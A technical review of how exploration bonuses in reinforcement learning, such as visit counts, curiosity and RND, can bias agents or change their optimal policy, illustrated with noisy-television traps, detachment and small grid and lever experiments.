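### Training ends first

The simplest reason the harm lasts is that researchers stop training while the bonus is still large. Whitney and colleagues trained agents for up to a million steps to control simulated robots. They tried bonus weights between 0.01 and 10, and a weight of 1 worked best overall. By the estimate above, a million steps can give about 100 states their 9,800 visits each, but a robot with several joints has far more distinguishable positions than that.

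They argue that a policy trained with a bonus stays biased for as long as the bonus is above zero, and they tested this on a 40-by-40 grid. The agent started in the lower left corner, the only goal was in the upper right, and the bonus was computed from exact visit counts. Before training, each agent received 20 episodes from a policy already skilled at the task. This separated the bias from the problem of discovery, because the agent did not need to explore to learn where the reward was.

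An agent trained on the task reward alone, with a variant of the DQN algorithm, soon learned the optimal policy. A second agent, trained with the bonus, kept finding new cells at a slow but steady rate instead of settling on the route to the goal. A third agent, which learned one policy for the task and another for exploring, reached the goal as reliably as the first agent and visited many more cells than the second. The data were therefore good enough to learn the task from, and exploring did not in itself prevent this. The harm came from training a single policy on the sum of the two rewards.

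For the grid's 1,600 cells, the visit-count estimate gives about 16 million steps at λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. The experiment was also deliberately unfavourable to bonuses, because exploration had nothing left to contribute. Whitney and colleagues also ran the same grid without the skilled data. After 100 episodes, neither the plain agent nor the one with the bonus had seen more than a small fraction of the cells. The researchers expected that only the agent with the bonus would eventually find the goal.

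### Counts that restart and bonuses that go stale

Training longer doesn't help with a per-episode bonus, because its visit counts reset every episode. In the goal-or-wander example with λ = 0.1, the agent must still visit each state 98 times before wandering stops being better than going to the goal, but now within a single episode. With 1,000 states, that would take about 98,000 steps.

Some bonuses combine a per-episode count with another measure. Schäfer and colleagues tested one called RIDE, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel designed to reward the agent for changing its surroundings:

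$$b_t = \frac{\lVert \varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t) \rVert^2}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}}$$

The numerator measures how much the features of the observation changed in one step, and N_ep counts visits within the current episode. The count stops the agent from moving back and forth between a few states for the bonus. But nothing in the formula makes the bonus fade over training, because opening the same door changes the features every time and the count resets when the episode ends.

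A lifetime bonus can also keep affecting learning at its old value after it has faded. Many agents store their past steps in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. In the usual design, which Whitney and colleagues describe, the agent computes the bonus when it takes a step and stores the total reward with that step. After the agent has returned 10,000 times, the current bonus is only 0.01, but the record of the first visit still includes a bonus of 1.

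If the buffer keeps every record and the agent samples them evenly, the stored bonuses for one state are 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and their average after N visits is about 2/√N, twice the current bonus. At λ = 1, this average takes about 39,000 visits to fall below 0.0101, while the current bonus takes about 9,800. Real buffers discard their oldest records, which reduces the effect.

Outdated bonuses slow down exploration too. Whitney and colleagues observed that an agent which updates its policy only between episodes goes to the most novel state and stays there for the rest of the episode, although the state loses its novelty within a few steps. In the worst case, the agent explores one new state per episode. Their method removes the outdated values by recomputing each bonus from the current counts when the agent learns from it.

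### Learning from the wrong data

Even if the bonus suddenly disappeared, the agent's value estimates would still be based on data from the places the bonus had led it to visit. An agent that has seldom followed the best route has few samples from it, so its estimates there are poor in practice, even though methods such as Q-learning can in principle learn about one policy from data that another policy collected.

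Schäfer and colleagues could observe this problem separately because they trained a second policy on the task reward alone, using data that a bonus-driven policy had collected. One version of their method corrects for the mismatch by weighting each step by the task policy's probability of the action divided by the bonus-driven policy's probability. If the bonus-driven policy takes an action 1% of the time and the task policy would take it 90% of the time, each example of that action counts 90 times, so a few lucky or unlucky samples can dominate the result.

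On a 14-by-14 grid, these weights were unstable, which seemed to coincide with some of the sudden drops in the task policy's score. Limiting the weights led to similar results. The two policies differed more when Schäfer and colleagues trained the exploring policy on the bonus alone. The task policy still learned the task from this data on a 10-by-10 grid, but its training appeared to suffer in a harder corridor task. These comparisons used only three runs each, but they suggest that keeping the bonus out of a policy's reward doesn't fully protect that policy from the bonus.

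### Detachment

A bonus can also do harm by running out too soon in the wrong place. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this detachment in *Go-Explore*. They observe that the agent uses up a novelty bonus. An agent might, for example, begin every episode between two mazes. By chance it enters the west maze first, and the bonus leads it about halfway through. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that maze completely.

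The unexplored half of the west maze still offers a large bonus. But the agent has already used up the bonus on the path there, so it gets no reward along the way for returning. It has probably also forgotten the route, because neural networks tend to lose old skills while they train on new data. If the task reward lies deep in the west maze, the agent may never find it.

Aubret and colleagues describe the forgetting in terms of Q-values. An agent that no longer visits a distant area has difficulty keeping an accurate estimate of its value. Going back may still score much higher under the mixed objective. Suppose λ = 1, γ = 0.99, and 100 unvisited states lie at the end of a 50-step path. Returning to them is worth at least 38, while roaming forever among states visited 10,000 times each is worth 1. The policy that maximises the mixed objective would return at once, but the agent doesn't because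 its learned values no longer include the far end of the path.

This makes detachment hard to fix by adjusting the bonus. Letting the bonus grow back over time would send the agent into the west maze again, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the same sequence of events could then repeat indefinitely. A replay buffer could preserve records of the abandoned path, but it would have to be large enough to keep them until the agent needs them, and very large buffers make training less stable.

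Ecoffet and colleagues proposed detachment as a hypothesis for why bonuses struggled on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, and direct evidence for it is thin. In a robot-arm task in the team's later paper, *First return, then explore*, an agent with a count-based bonus found no reward in a billion frames, but they attribute this to a different problem, derailment. A derailed agent is still drawn to a promising state, but its random exploratory actions spoil the precise movements it needs to get back there, whereas in detachment the bonus along the way is gone. In all 20 runs the arm closed its gripper around the object at some point. In 18 of them it did so less than about a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, even though the rarer states often had some of the highest bonuses.

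Go-Explore's much higher scores on both games can't show how much of the earlier failure was due to detachment. The algorithm keeps an archive of promising states, which prevents detachment, but it also returns to them without random actions, which guards against derailment.

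## What happens when novelty never runs out?

A curiosity bonus that rewards prediction error may never fade if part of the world is random, because the agent can't learn to predict that part however often it sees it. The bonus then settles above zero and can permanently change the optimal policy. A count-based bonus may outlast the training run, but it eventually becomes harmless.

### Errors that practice cannot remove

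Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. A model that minimises its squared error learns to predict the average, 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 on every step. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, watching the screen forever returns 2.5, while following a familiar route to a goal worth 1 that is 20 steps away returns 0.83. Watching is still the better policy after a billion visits, whereas in the goal-or-wander example, with a count-based bonus of the same weight, wandering stopped being the better policy after about 98 visits to each state.

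Researchers therefore distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which learning can remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. Prediction error includes both. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2022) considers a bonus that is larger when the model assigned the outcome a lower probability. With unlimited experience, this bonus converges to the entropy of the transition, the average number of bits needed to report the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a die 2.6 bits and a television that picks one of 30 channels at random 4.9 bits. An agent with a perfect model of all three would still earn the largest bonus from the television.

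The same problem can occur in a world without randomness. In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues also attribute lasting prediction error to models that are too simple or lack necessary information, and to training that fails to find the best predictor. For example, an agent that can't see behind a door can't predict what will appear when it opens, even if the room was fixed in advance.

### A television in a maze

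In the standard thought experiment, a curious agent finds a television showing static and never leaves. Burda and colleagues had not seen this happen in games in their large-scale study of curiosity, so they built a 3D maze with nine rooms to test for it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The agent never found the goal without a curiosity bonus, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

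Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched to a random channel. They measured the average task reward during training for two versions of the bonus, which differed in how they turned images into features. The television drastically slowed learning with both, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This slowdown does not show that the television changed the optimal policy, because the policy those agents learned may have been the best one for the mixed objective all along.

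One of the two versions used the features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. These features can filter out changes that the agent does not cause, but not changes on a television that the agent controls with a remote.

The noisy-television problem also occurred in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They trained one agent with a bonus for failing to predict the features of the next image and left the rest of the RND method unchanged. This agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not know whether one more step would take it across, so its prediction error stayed high. It averaged 400 points, while an agent without a bonus averaged 2,497.

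### How RND resists noise, and when it fails

RND was supposed to avoid this problem, because copying a fixed network involves no randomness. The copying network can also be made large enough to represent the fixed one, so that lasting error doesn't come from an overly simple model. The remaining error comes mainly from a lack of data, which the bonus is meant to measure.

A random screen can keep producing new images. If a television has 30 equally likely channels, then after 3,000 viewings the agent has seen each about 100 times, and a bonus based on exact counts has fallen to 0.1. If it has a million channels, almost every image is still new after 3,000 viewings and the bonus is still close to 1. The same is true of static, which practically never repeats. RND is less extreme than exact counting because its predictor generalises between similar images, but the predictor still needs a great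 deal of data to copy the fixed network accurately on every possible pattern of noise.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tested this in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. They gave agents an extra action that replaced the next frame with greyscale photographs, and trained them on the bonus alone. RND did well without this action but was vulnerable to the trap when the action was available. They concluded that RND can escape a random trap unless the trap contains many new states.

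### Dancing with skulls

RND agents also showed a behaviour that doesn't require randomness. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept seeking out danger by jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall*. They suggested that dangerous states continue to produce a large bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

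This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The agent also started dancing only after collecting the rewards it knew about, so the observation doesn't show that it gave up easy points. It does risk losing lives it could have used to find more distant rewards. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the behaviour as a version of the noisy television problem and an example of RND changing the optimal policy.

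How much an agent loses by dying depends on whether its bonuses stop at "game over". Burda and colleagues let them continue, and explain why using the example of a player called Alice, who is attempting a tricky jump towards a room she suspects is there. If her future bonuses stopped at death, she might avoid the jump even though the room would be very interesting. In reality, if she dies, she loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar part of the game.

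Suppose the agent earns a bonus b per step where it is now, and would have to replay m familiar steps without a bonus to get back. With γ = 0.99, dying costs 100b if bonuses stop at death. If they continue, it costs

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 18b for a replay of 20 steps and 95b for one of 300 steps. Continuing the bonuses therefore makes death much cheaper near the start of the game but hardly changes its cost deep inside the pyramid. The sum of task rewards still stops at death, but this does not deter an agent that expects no more task reward in the current game.

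In experiments, letting the bonus continue led agents to explore more rooms, with or without task reward. With task reward, however, the average score was about the same whether or not the bonus continued.

### The blank wall

Rewarding an agent for predictable observations causes the opposite failure. Lidayan and colleagues describe how such an agent can sit in front of a blank wall forever, because no other view is easier to predict. The rationale for this reward is that unpredictable places tend to be dangerous, which makes sense for a robot on unstable ground. In a safe maze, however, the reward discourages the agent from exploring at all.

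Even a small penalty for surprise can keep the agent at the wall. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of c for each step towards a goal with reward 1, and no penalty for facing the wall. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 100 steps away, the discounted penalties add up to 63c and the discounted reward is 0.37, so staying at the wall is better whenever c exceeds 0.0058. If the maze isn't random, the surprise would disappear once the agent had walked the route often enough. But an agent that stays at the wall never walks the route, so it can remain there even though walking to the goal would eventually be the better policy.

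Lidayan and colleagues attribute both failures to a reward that does not match the real value of the agent's actions. Static is useless despite being unpredictable, and a predictable wall is usually no safer than the rest of the maze.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a bonus for prediction error in 1991 and, in the same year, a way to make it less sensitive to noise. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write one version of the newer bonus as

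$$b_t = e_t(\text{before the update}) - e_t(\text{after the update})$$

where e is the model's error on the latest transition and the update is one training step on that same transition. The agent earns a bonus for getting better at predicting, so in principle it earns nothing for watching static.

In practice this formula can still reward noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for the random screen, and each update moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the observed value. If the screen shows 1, the prediction rises to 0.55 and the error on that observation falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The agent receives a reward of 0.05, although the model is no better at predicting the next image. It will keep receiving an average of 0.05 per step unless the updates get smaller. Bhaskara and Wang also point out that the error after the update is a noisy estimate of the error that will remain after training,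 and is accurate only once the model has nearly finished learning.

Measuring the error on new observations avoids this problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) trains a second network to predict how large the previous model's error would have been for a given observation and action. The bonus is this expected error minus the current model's error on what the agent then sees. For static, both errors are the same on average, so the bonus averages zero. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the paper proves that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In the experiments, agents with this bonus explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with earlier bonuses.

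### Subtracting the noise

Another approach is to estimate how much of the error comes from noise and subtract it. The network of Mavor-Parker and colleagues has two outputs, a prediction of the next state ŝ and an estimate σ̂² of how much the real outcome will vary around it. Leaving out an average over the parts of the observation, the bonus is

$$b_t = (s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1}$$

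where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For the random screen, the error and the noise are both 0.25, so with η = 1 the bonus is zero.

The tests of this bonus used grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action scrambled about half of the agent's next observation. An agent with a plain prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states when this action was available, but the action hardly affected the agent whose bonus subtracted the noise.

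The method depends on a good noise estimate, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn can be unreliable in unfamiliar places. An agent may then mistake something learnable for noise and avoid it. Subtracting too much of the estimated noise can also drive the agent away. In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, the team used η = 2, which would make the average bonus for a perfectly understood random screen −0.25. A penalty like this can also change the optimal policy, because the best route to a goal may lead past something random.

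Bhaskara and Wang subtract a learned estimate of the error that would remain after training. They argue that a network can learn how hard an event is to predict sooner than it can learn to predict the event. In a grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, their bonus led to faster learning and a more accurate world model than prediction error, visit counts or RND did. This result shows better exploration, but they did not measure task reward there, so it does not show whether the final policy improved.

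*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) combines a reward for removable uncertainty with a penalty for noise, but reduces the penalty when a noisy state is likely to lead to something learnable. An agent could then cross a noisy corridor to reach an unexplored room without receiving the full penalty.

### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

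Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. They give the example of someone who bets that a hidden die will show six and loses. The person could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, and the loss then follows from the rules. Someone who did not know the rules could not explain the result even afterwards, and would learn something by playing again.

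Their method gives one network the state, the action and the outcome, and trains it to produce a short code for whatever was unpredictable. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this code, and the bonus includes the reconstruction error. The first network could make every reconstruction perfect by copying the whole outcome into the code, so a further term penalises the code for containing information about the state and action. For the random screen, the code only has to be "0" or "1", and the bonus disappears.

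Jarrett and colleagues added this method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity agent that predicts a learned summary of future observations. They trained agents on the bonus alone in a small maze and counted how many of four markers the agent reached in 500 steps. Without noise, BYOL-Explore, RND and the hindsight agent each reached all four markers. In a noisy version of the maze, random pixels covered the agent's view whenever it chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore then did nothing endlessly and RND also did much worse, while the hindsight agent did as well as before. Each result comes from three runs.

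In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress without task reward, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well, so resisting noise did not hurt the hindsight agent's performance there. The proof that the bonus disappears assumes that the networks can represent the world exactly and that training finds the best solution. Otherwise some bonus remains, even for events the agent has seen many times.

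### Getting used to surprises

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2023) keeps the prediction error but rewards the agent only if the error itself is unfamiliar. The error is a list of numbers, the difference between what the model predicted and what the agent saw. A memory network reconstructs this list, partly from earlier errors in the same episode, and the bonus is the reconstruction error. The bonus can therefore shrink as a surprise becomes familiar, even if the agent still can't predict it.

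They tested the method in a 3D maze where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and the agent could choose at any time to look at static. The agent without a bonus earned about 0.85 on average. Plain RND did worse than that, but adding the memory raised its score by around 25%, to about 0.9. The memory weakened the distraction but did not remove it, since both RND agents still received a larger bonus for static than for ordinary walls or the sight of the goal.

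Le and colleagues also tried the memory with four bonuses on grid worlds without a television. Never Give Up combines a per-episode bonus with a lifetime one, and the autoencoder bonus is a network's error in reconstructing the current state. The table gives the task return, averaged over five runs and multiplied by 100. In Key-Door the agent must find a key and open a door, and in Lava-Crossing it must reach a goal without stepping into lava.

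| Bonus | Key-Door | Key-Door with memory | Lava-Crossing | Lava-Crossing with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | – | 78.0 | – |
| RND | 48.3 | 79.3 | 25.0 | 71.1 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 5.9 | 4.7 | 56.2 | 84.6 |
| Never Give Up | 64.4 | 83.4 | 42.2 | 69.5 |
| Autoencoder | 1.4 | 91.2 | 29.0 | 70.9 |

In Key-Door, an agent without a bonus learned nothing. In Lava-Crossing, all four plain bonuses lowered performance on average, although results for three varied widely between runs. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to dangerous states that were hard to predict and attracted the agent, much like the skulls. Adding the memory recovered most of the loss, but three of the four bonuses still did worse than no bonus.

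### Learnable distractions

A bonus that ignores noise completely still rewards the agent for learning things the task doesn't require. Suppose the television shows a fixed film of 100,000 frames instead of static. The agent can learn to predict every frame, so a bonus for learning progress rewards it for watching until it has memorised the film. Subtracting noise or using hindsight does not help, because the film contains no noise. The bonus eventually disappears, so it changes the optimal policy only temporarily, as a count-based bonus does. But a large world can contain more than an agent can learn before training ends.

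Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the extra task reward that an ideal agent could expect because of what it has learned. By this measure, the film has no value, while exploring an empty part of a maze has some because it narrows down where the goal could be. A bonus based only on the agent's predictions can't measure this value because it doesn't account for how the information will help with the task.

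A bonus also does not necessarily favour the most informative behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies a machine with an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine or play with a display that shows digits in random colours when the agent presses buttons. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. Playing with the display teaches the agent nothing, because the agent already knows the display's rule.

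The optimal policies were calculated exactly, so the result does not come from failures of learning. A bonus for surprise favours the display at any discount factor below 1, because both choices are equally surprising at the start but the active display then adds one random bit every other step. A count-based bonus also favours the display if the agent acts for at least 64 steps. Some bonuses for changes in the agent's beliefs fail too, because gathering less evidence in several stages can earn a larger bonus than getting a complete answer at once. The undiscounted total of information gained avoids this fault when there are finitely many possible worlds, but it measures what the agent learns rather than how much task reward it earns.

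In experiments on the Atari game *Bank Heist*, resisting noise lowered the score in one case and raised it in another. The player robs banks in a maze while avoiding the police. The banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves the maze and returns, and the agent can't predict when its dynamite will explode. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with an ordinary curiosity bonus kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. It got a high score by accident, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. The agent that subtracted noise explored more of the maze but scored poorly. In the same game, Jarrett and colleagues' hindsight agent, which also resists noise, scored far more than BYOL-Explore, which had become trapped by the randomness.

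## What do small experiments with a known best policy show?

When an agent with a bonus scores poorly in a large game, the cause is hard to identify. The bonus may have changed the optimal policy, training may have ended before the bonus faded, or the agent may have got stuck before it found the rewards. Nobody knows the best policy for such a game, but in a small task researchers can work it out by hand, measure how far each agent falls short of it, and often calculate whether the bonus changed the optimal policy.

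*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as settled that count-based bonuses, curiosity bonuses and RND can change the optimal policy. The small experiments support this, but in several of them agents also fail for other reasons.

### A key, a door and a goal

Forbes and colleagues used DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the bottom right corner. It sees at most a 7-by-7 area in front of it, and the layout varies between episodes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward, and each episode lasts at most 640 steps. The best policy takes the quickest route, so the average episode length shows how close an agent is to optimal.

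The bonus was λ/n on the nth visit to a tile within an episode, with separate counts for visits with and without the key.

An agent can collect the bonus by waiting, because turning left and right on the spot counts as visiting the tile again. Suppose it stands next to the goal on a tile it has visited n times. Forbes and colleagues show that waiting t steps before entering is better than entering at once if

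$$1-\gamma^t < \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i\,\frac{\lambda}{n+i+1}$$

The left side is the loss from reaching the goal t steps later, and the right side is the bonus from waiting. For a single step, the condition becomes 1 − γ < λ/(n + 1). If one step of waiting isn't worthwhile, further steps aren't either, because the bonus keeps shrinking.

The experiments used three settings. With λ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, each step of delay lowers the return by 0.01 and waiting adds at most 0.0025, so waiting is never worthwhile. The other two settings use γ = 0.995, which reduces the loss per step of delay to 0.005. At λ = 0.02, the first two waits on a tile each add more than that, and at λ = 0.025 the first three do. The agent can also collect intrinsic reward by visiting other tiles. At λ = 0.025, each of the first four visits to a tile adds more than 0.005, and the grid has about 30 open tiles, so the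 best policy for the mixed objective probably takes more than 100 steps.

Forbes and colleagues trained their agents for 10 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. They compared agents with no bonus, the plain bonus, and a corrected bonus. On the last step of an episode, the corrected bonus subtracts all the bonuses given earlier, adjusted for discounting. A "centred" version also subtracts the average bonus on every step before the last. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper on the same experiments, adds versions that subtract each bonus one or ten steps after it is given. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training.

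| Agent | λ = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | λ = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | λ = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | never learned | never learned |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Taken back at the end, centred | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Taken back at the end | 37.1 | never learned | never learned |
| Taken back after 10 steps, centred | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
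| Taken back after 1 step, centred | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |
| Taken back after 1 step | 36.2 | never learned | 35.7 |

At the weakest setting, the plain bonus cut training from 2.95 million steps to 1.46 million, but the resulting policy took 1.4 more steps than the one trained without a bonus. Since waiting is never worthwhile at this setting, the extra steps probably come from imperfect learning or from detours over unvisited tiles, which the waiting condition doesn't cover.

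At the strongest setting, the agent with the plain bonus took 62.0 steps, about 26 more than the best agent in the table. This increase matches the direction the calculation predicts if the bonus changes the optimal policy, although the agent took far fewer than the 100 or more steps that would have maximised its total reward. More training would not have removed the incentive to take extra steps, because a per-episode bonus doesn't shrink as training continues.

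But a changed optimum may not explain the whole gap. The centred bonus that is subtracted at the end leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the agent trained with it still took 51.2 steps, about 15 more than the best policy. Some of the plain agent's extra steps could likewise be due to incomplete learning, so the difference between 62.0 and 51.2 steps doesn't measure how much harm the changed optimum did.

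Some agents in the table got stuck. Without a bonus, the agent learned the task at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.995, where its episodes averaged about 635 of the possible 640 steps. The uncentred bonus that is deducted on the last step had the same result, even though it preserves the optimal policy. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent initially learns from the large deduction that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, and in DoorKey those are the places near the goal.

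Each agent appears to have been trained only once at each setting. Most of the differences in the table are statistically significant, but the tests compare records from the end of training, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained.

### Walking along a cliff

The same two papers include a simpler task in which the agent starts at one end of a cliff and the goal is at the other. Reaching the goal gives 100, stepping off the cliff gives −100 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −1. The best route runs along the edge and takes 13 steps, for a total of 88.

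In the first version of the experiment, Forbes and colleagues trained each type of Q-learning agent in ten runs of 4,000 episodes. The agent without a bonus learned to reach the goal, but the agent with an RND bonus did not. The agent with the centred version of the corrected bonus did as well as the one without a bonus, but the agent with the uncentred version also failed to reach the goal.

Forbes and colleagues say in a footnote that this result is not a criticism of RND. They deliberately chose a bonus that was bad for the task to test whether their correction could neutralise it. The grid is so small that random actions are enough to find the goal, so exploration had little to contribute, as in Whitney and colleagues' 40-by-40 grid. RND's copying network would normally have learned such a small grid quickly, making the bonus fade, so they slowed the network's learning and multiplied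 the bonus by 1,000.

With γ = 0.99, postponing the goal by one step lowers the return by 1 for the extra step and by about 1 for the delay in receiving the 100. A bonus of just over 2 per step is enough to make postponing worthwhile, and a multiplier of 1,000 produces that bonus from a copying error of about 0.002. The experiment shows that a strong bonus that doesn't fade can keep an agent from a goal it would otherwise have found easily, but it can't show how often this happens with RND at its usual settings.

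The longer paper also reports a different result. Forbes and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight kinds of agent and 5,000 episodes. The RND agent was again the slowest, but its return caught up with the others' at around 4,000 episodes, the point at which the first experiment had stopped. The agent without a bonus needed only about 500. The researchers had also reduced random exploration faster, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 within 180 episodes instead of 2,250, so the longer training may not be the only reason that the RND agent now reached the goal. In this version, the main harm from the RND bonus is that it biases the agent for most of training.

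Training scores can be misleading here because the agents act at random 10% of the time. An agent walking along the edge has a 2.5% chance per step of going off the cliff, so it falls in about one episode in five. A longer route away from the edge can therefore score higher in training, although it is worse for an agent that makes no random moves. When Forbes and colleagues tested the final policies without random actions, only the agents without a bonus and the two kinds whose bonus was subtracted again after one step consistently took the 13-step route.

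The RND agent's prediction error lasted because its predictor network learned so slowly. Nothing in this grid is random, so the agent's behaviour is not a textbook case of the noisy television problem, although it has been described as one.

The two papers' results differ more on a longer cliff, a 4 by 50 grid where random actions rarely reach the goal. In the first paper, no agent learned a stable route in 10,000 episodes. The RND agents never got past the 42nd column, and the agents with the centred correction did better than those without a bonus but still usually fell. In the longer paper, the final policies of all eight kinds of agent reached the goal, and their average routes differed by only about one step. The agent without a bonus was among the best. Both papers list the same number of episodes, exploration schedule and RND settings, so it is unclear why the results differ. Neither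 result gives much evidence that a bonus changes the final policy.

### A corridor of moving dots

Chen and colleagues built a small game to reproduce their example of a corridor that distracts the agent from the task. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a location near the top of the map. A corridor along the bottom contains red dots, which the game places at random at the start of each episode. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 area around itself. Because the dots keep appearing in new places, they produce an RND bonus throughout training.

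Chen and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, with five runs of each. One learned from the task reward alone, one from the task reward plus an RND bonus, and one used their own algorithm, which adjusts the importance of the bonus during training. The agent with plain RND earned the least task reward. The agent without a bonus did much better, though slightly worse than the agent with the adjustable bonus. The researchers suggest that the agent without a bonus may have missed the goal in some runs because it had nothing to guide it there.

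They present this as an example of the bias that comes from maximising a mixed objective, but the optimum may not have changed. With γ = 0.99, staying at the rewarding location forever gives a return of 100, or about 83 from 20 steps away. If episodes are long, the weighted bonus in the corridor would have to average more than 0.83 per step for staying there to be better. With a smaller bonus, an agent that stays in the corridor has failed to find a policy that is better even by the mixed objective.

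Chen and colleagues' description fits this second explanation, in which the learner is trapped. They say the corridor's bonus is easier to obtain than the task reward, so an agent can end up exploring the corridor without ever discovering the reward at the top. Learning curves of average task reward can't distinguish an agent that never found the reward from one that found it and went back to the dots. A useful test would be to start some agents at the rewarding location and see whether they leave.

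### One hundred levers

The best policy is easier to calculate in a task with a single state. Lidayan and colleagues gave a DQN agent 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 while the others give nothing. The task never ends, so the best policy is to pull that lever every time, for a return of 100 with their discount factor of 0.9. They trained three kinds of agent, with 32 runs of each.

The first had no bonus and relied on random pulls. Its first 20 pulls were random, and over the next 100 steps the share of random pulls fell to 5%. By then, an agent has only about a 52% chance of having hit the paying lever through random pulls alone, so many of these agents could go a long time without finding it.

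The second agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. This bonus is zero if the agent pulled the same lever all ten times and highest if it pulled ten different levers. An agent that rotates through ten levers, including the rewarded one, earns a bonus of 23 on every step (with natural logarithms) and a task reward of 10 on every tenth step. Its total averages 24 per step, compared with 10 for pulling the rewarded lever every time, and no other pattern earns more on average. The policy that maximises the mixed objective therefore gives up nine tenths of the task reward.

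DQN agents can't carry out this rotation reliably, because the task has only one state and they have no record of their recent pulls. Instead, they alternated between pulling the rewarded lever and pulling others to raise the bonus. They earned more total reward than they would have by always pulling the rewarded lever, but less task reward.

The third agent received a potential-based bonus, equal to the discounted number of different levers it had tried after a pull minus the number it had tried before. If it has tried m levers, pulling a new one gives a bonus of 0.9 − 0.1m and repeating an old one gives −0.1m. The bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher, which encourages exploration. Once the agent stops trying new levers, every pull gives the same bonus, so the bonus no longer affects which lever is best. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still learned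 to pull the rewarded lever every time.

This is one of the clearest demonstrations of a changed optimum among these experiments, because the calculation and the observed behaviour agree. But unlike a count-based novelty bonus, the entropy bonus never fades, because it rewards variety even among levers that the agent has tried thousands of times. The result also depends on the weight. By the same calculation, always pulling the rewarded lever would give the highest total if the weight were 3 instead of 10.

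### A television in a row of eight states

Lidayan and colleagues also tested a real curiosity bonus in a task small enough to solve by hand. Eight states, numbered 0 to 7, lie in a row. The agent starts in state 0, the only reward is in state 7, and an episode lasts eight steps. The agent can move left, move right or watch television. Watching has no effect in most states, but in states 1 and 2 it sends the agent to one of those two states at random.

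The agent predicts each next state from the transitions it has seen, and the bonus is η/2 times the distance between the predicted state and the actual one. After trying an ordinary move once, the agent predicts its result correctly. When the agent watches television, its prediction is wrong half the time however much it practises, so the average bonus is η/4 per step.

With η = 4, this comes to 1 per step. The agent can reach the television in one step and watch for seven, for a return of 5.7 with a discount factor of 0.95. Walking to state 7 takes seven steps, so the agent can collect a reward of 1 at most twice, for a return of no more than 1.4. Watching television is therefore the better policy for the mixed objective.

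In 20 runs, Q-learning agents with the curiosity bonus earned almost no task reward but a high total reward. In state 3, they estimated a higher value for moving left towards the television than for moving right towards the task reward. Lidayan and colleagues report that agents reliably settled on watching television when η was 4 or more. By the calculation above, watching becomes the better policy at an η of about 1, so a bonus can change the optimal policy before it is large enough to make agents reliably learn the new one.

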